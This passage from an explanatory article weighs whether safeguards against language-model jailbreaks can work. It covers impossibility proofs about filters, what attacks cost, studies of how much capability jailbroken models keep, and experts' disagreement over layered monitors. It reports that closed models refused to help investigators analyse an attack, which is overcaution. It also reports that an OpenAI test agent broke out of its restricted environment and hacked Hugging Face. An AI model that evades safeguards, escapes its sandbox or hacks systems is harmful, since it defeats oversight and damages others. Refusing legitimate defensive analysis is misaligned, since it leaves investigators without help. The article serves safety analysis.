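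The researchers also proved that for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can recognise harmful answers, even if it runs longer than the model. They acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but they argue that attacks which once looked artificial have later caused real losses, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

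They conclude that safety cannot come only from filters outside the model. That conclusion applies only partly to Anthropic's production system, because the system's first check reads the model's internal signals. The system also sends so little traffic to a separate classifier that the company could use a slower and more capable one.

### Existence and price

The usual reply to these results is that they prove some jailbreak exists but don't show that anyone can find it cheaply. A combination lock is still useful even though some combination opens it. FAR.AI's minimum estimate is about $43 per candidate jailbreak. The theorems would still be true if only one candidate in a billion worked, but a random search would then cost about $43 billion.

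This reply is strong against the two papers on filters, which don't estimate what an attack on a real product would cost. It is weaker against Wolf and colleagues, because their proof includes a method for constructing the prompt, and they used it successfully on a Llama model with safety training. They needed a second model, trained to behave badly, as a stand-in for the bad part. Someone with an open-weight model can train one, but a closed model with several classifiers is a much harder target.

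In June, US officials reportedly demanded that Anthropic guarantee a general-purpose model against every jailbreak. The impossibility results show that no company can do this. But an attacker's decision depends on the price of a jailbreak, which only tests on real systems can measure.

### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A jailbreak is worth less if it makes the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with harmless questions, because correct answers about maths are much easier to check than instructions for a bomb. They made models refuse questions on maths or biology, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original model. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

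tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

If a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the jailbreak tax is 25%. Nikolić and colleagues found taxes of up to 92% in maths, while some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. Jailbreaks that prevented refusals equally well could differ greatly in the quality of the resulting answers.

The jailbreak tax is much lower for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Anthropic models, using multiple-choice science questions. The average tax was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 when it had the most time to reason, partly because stronger models are better at reading disguised requests. With the strongest automated attack, Opus 4.6 lost about 2% of its performance.

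Small losses can compound over a long project. If a ten-step task needed a correct answer at every step, and the tax reduced the chance of each one independently, a 7.7% tax would cut the chance of completing the task by 55% (1 − 0.923¹⁰), and a 2% tax would cut it by 18%. An attacker who could check answers and retry would lose less.

The study may understate the loss in real attacks. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and reported the best score, but an attacker without an answer key would not know which way was best. Performance also fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test, Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task as an agent, and the average loss was 40%. Even so, Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. That seems right, because attackers can choose the jailbreaks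 that reduce performance least.

### Cheaper AI makes more attacks pay

Falling AI prices can make an attack worthwhile even if jailbreaks become no easier to find. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of a cyberattack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and developing the attack. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software and used the same crude method on every victim.

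AI could change this by doing work that used to need a person. If an attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns $10 per victim, it needs 5,000 victims to break even. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the attack needs only 50 victims, which makes many programs with few users worth attacking.

AI can also find more to steal from each victim. Carlini and colleagues searched for passwords in half a million emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. A conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and found just over 300. A language model cost roughly $60 to $100 and found over 600, with fewer false alarms. They calculated that the extra cost would pay off if a password was worth more than 40 cents. They also noted that one small model was more precise at this task than the original GPT-4 and cost a hundredth as much.

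In the cost-sharing model, cheaper AI lowers *C* and can raise *G*. It also makes more targets profitable, which spreads the cost of finding a jailbreak over more uses. A safeguard that costs the same to break every year would therefore deter fewer attackers each year. But heavy use also helps the company notice the jailbreak, and much of the attackers' work, such as searching stolen emails, may not need a guarded model. Lower prices also help defenders, who can afford to check more traffic with better classifiers.

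### Why Gleave changed his mind

Gleave spent about a decade working on attacks against AI systems and mostly argued that attackers would keep the advantage. By the summer of 2026 he had changed his mind about attempts to get harmful help from language models, an area he now considers "defense dominant with the right technologies".

His main reason is that a jailbreaker has to do much more than someone fooling an image classifier, who may only need to make a tiny change to a picture. To get detailed help, a jailbreaker has to make the model understand a harmful request and cooperate for thousands of words without triggering any monitor. Gleave said that a jailbroken model usually still writes about the harm in its intermediate reasoning, where a monitor can detect it. If limited to one safeguard, he would choose a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the answer.

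Gleave also said that finding a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models takes his team weeks. AISI needed only six hours for GPT-5.5, so the time varies with the model, the kind of harm and what the testers know about the safeguards. He accepts that a government or a rich criminal group could still succeed.

Williams-King and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, predicting that attackers would keep winning until developers built models on more secure principles. Their main comparison is with memory errors, the programming mistakes behind about 70% of reported software flaws. Decades of patches and defences have not stopped attackers from exploiting these errors, and the lasting solution is to use programming languages that prevent them. They also cite one short phrase that got past the standing instructions on OpenAI's models for 22 months.

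The two views conflict less than they seem to. Williams-King and colleagues were mainly criticising safety training added to a finished model, while Gleave was describing such training combined with classifiers, monitoring and bans. Both think a developer who invests enough can change the balance between attackers and defenders.

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the layers fail together. If three layers each stopped 80% of attacks independently, 0.8% would get through (0.2³). If the same attacks beat all three, 20% would. Gleave said that real layers are strongly correlated. He warned that monitors that read a model's internal signals can make this worse, because one trick that distorts those signals may defeat several monitors. He prefers a few strong safeguards to many weak ones.

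Gleave is less optimistic about knowledge that serves both attack and defence. In 2026, an OpenAI test agent broke out of its restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gleave, the investigators had to use an open-weight model to analyse the attack because closed models refused to help. He thinks companies should answer many such requests and accept some misuse, so society also has to get better at withstanding attacks. That is harder in biology than in software, because software makers may eventually be able to rewrite vulnerable programs in safer languages, but nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses. In biology, he expects safeguards mainly to delay attacks while other protections are developed.
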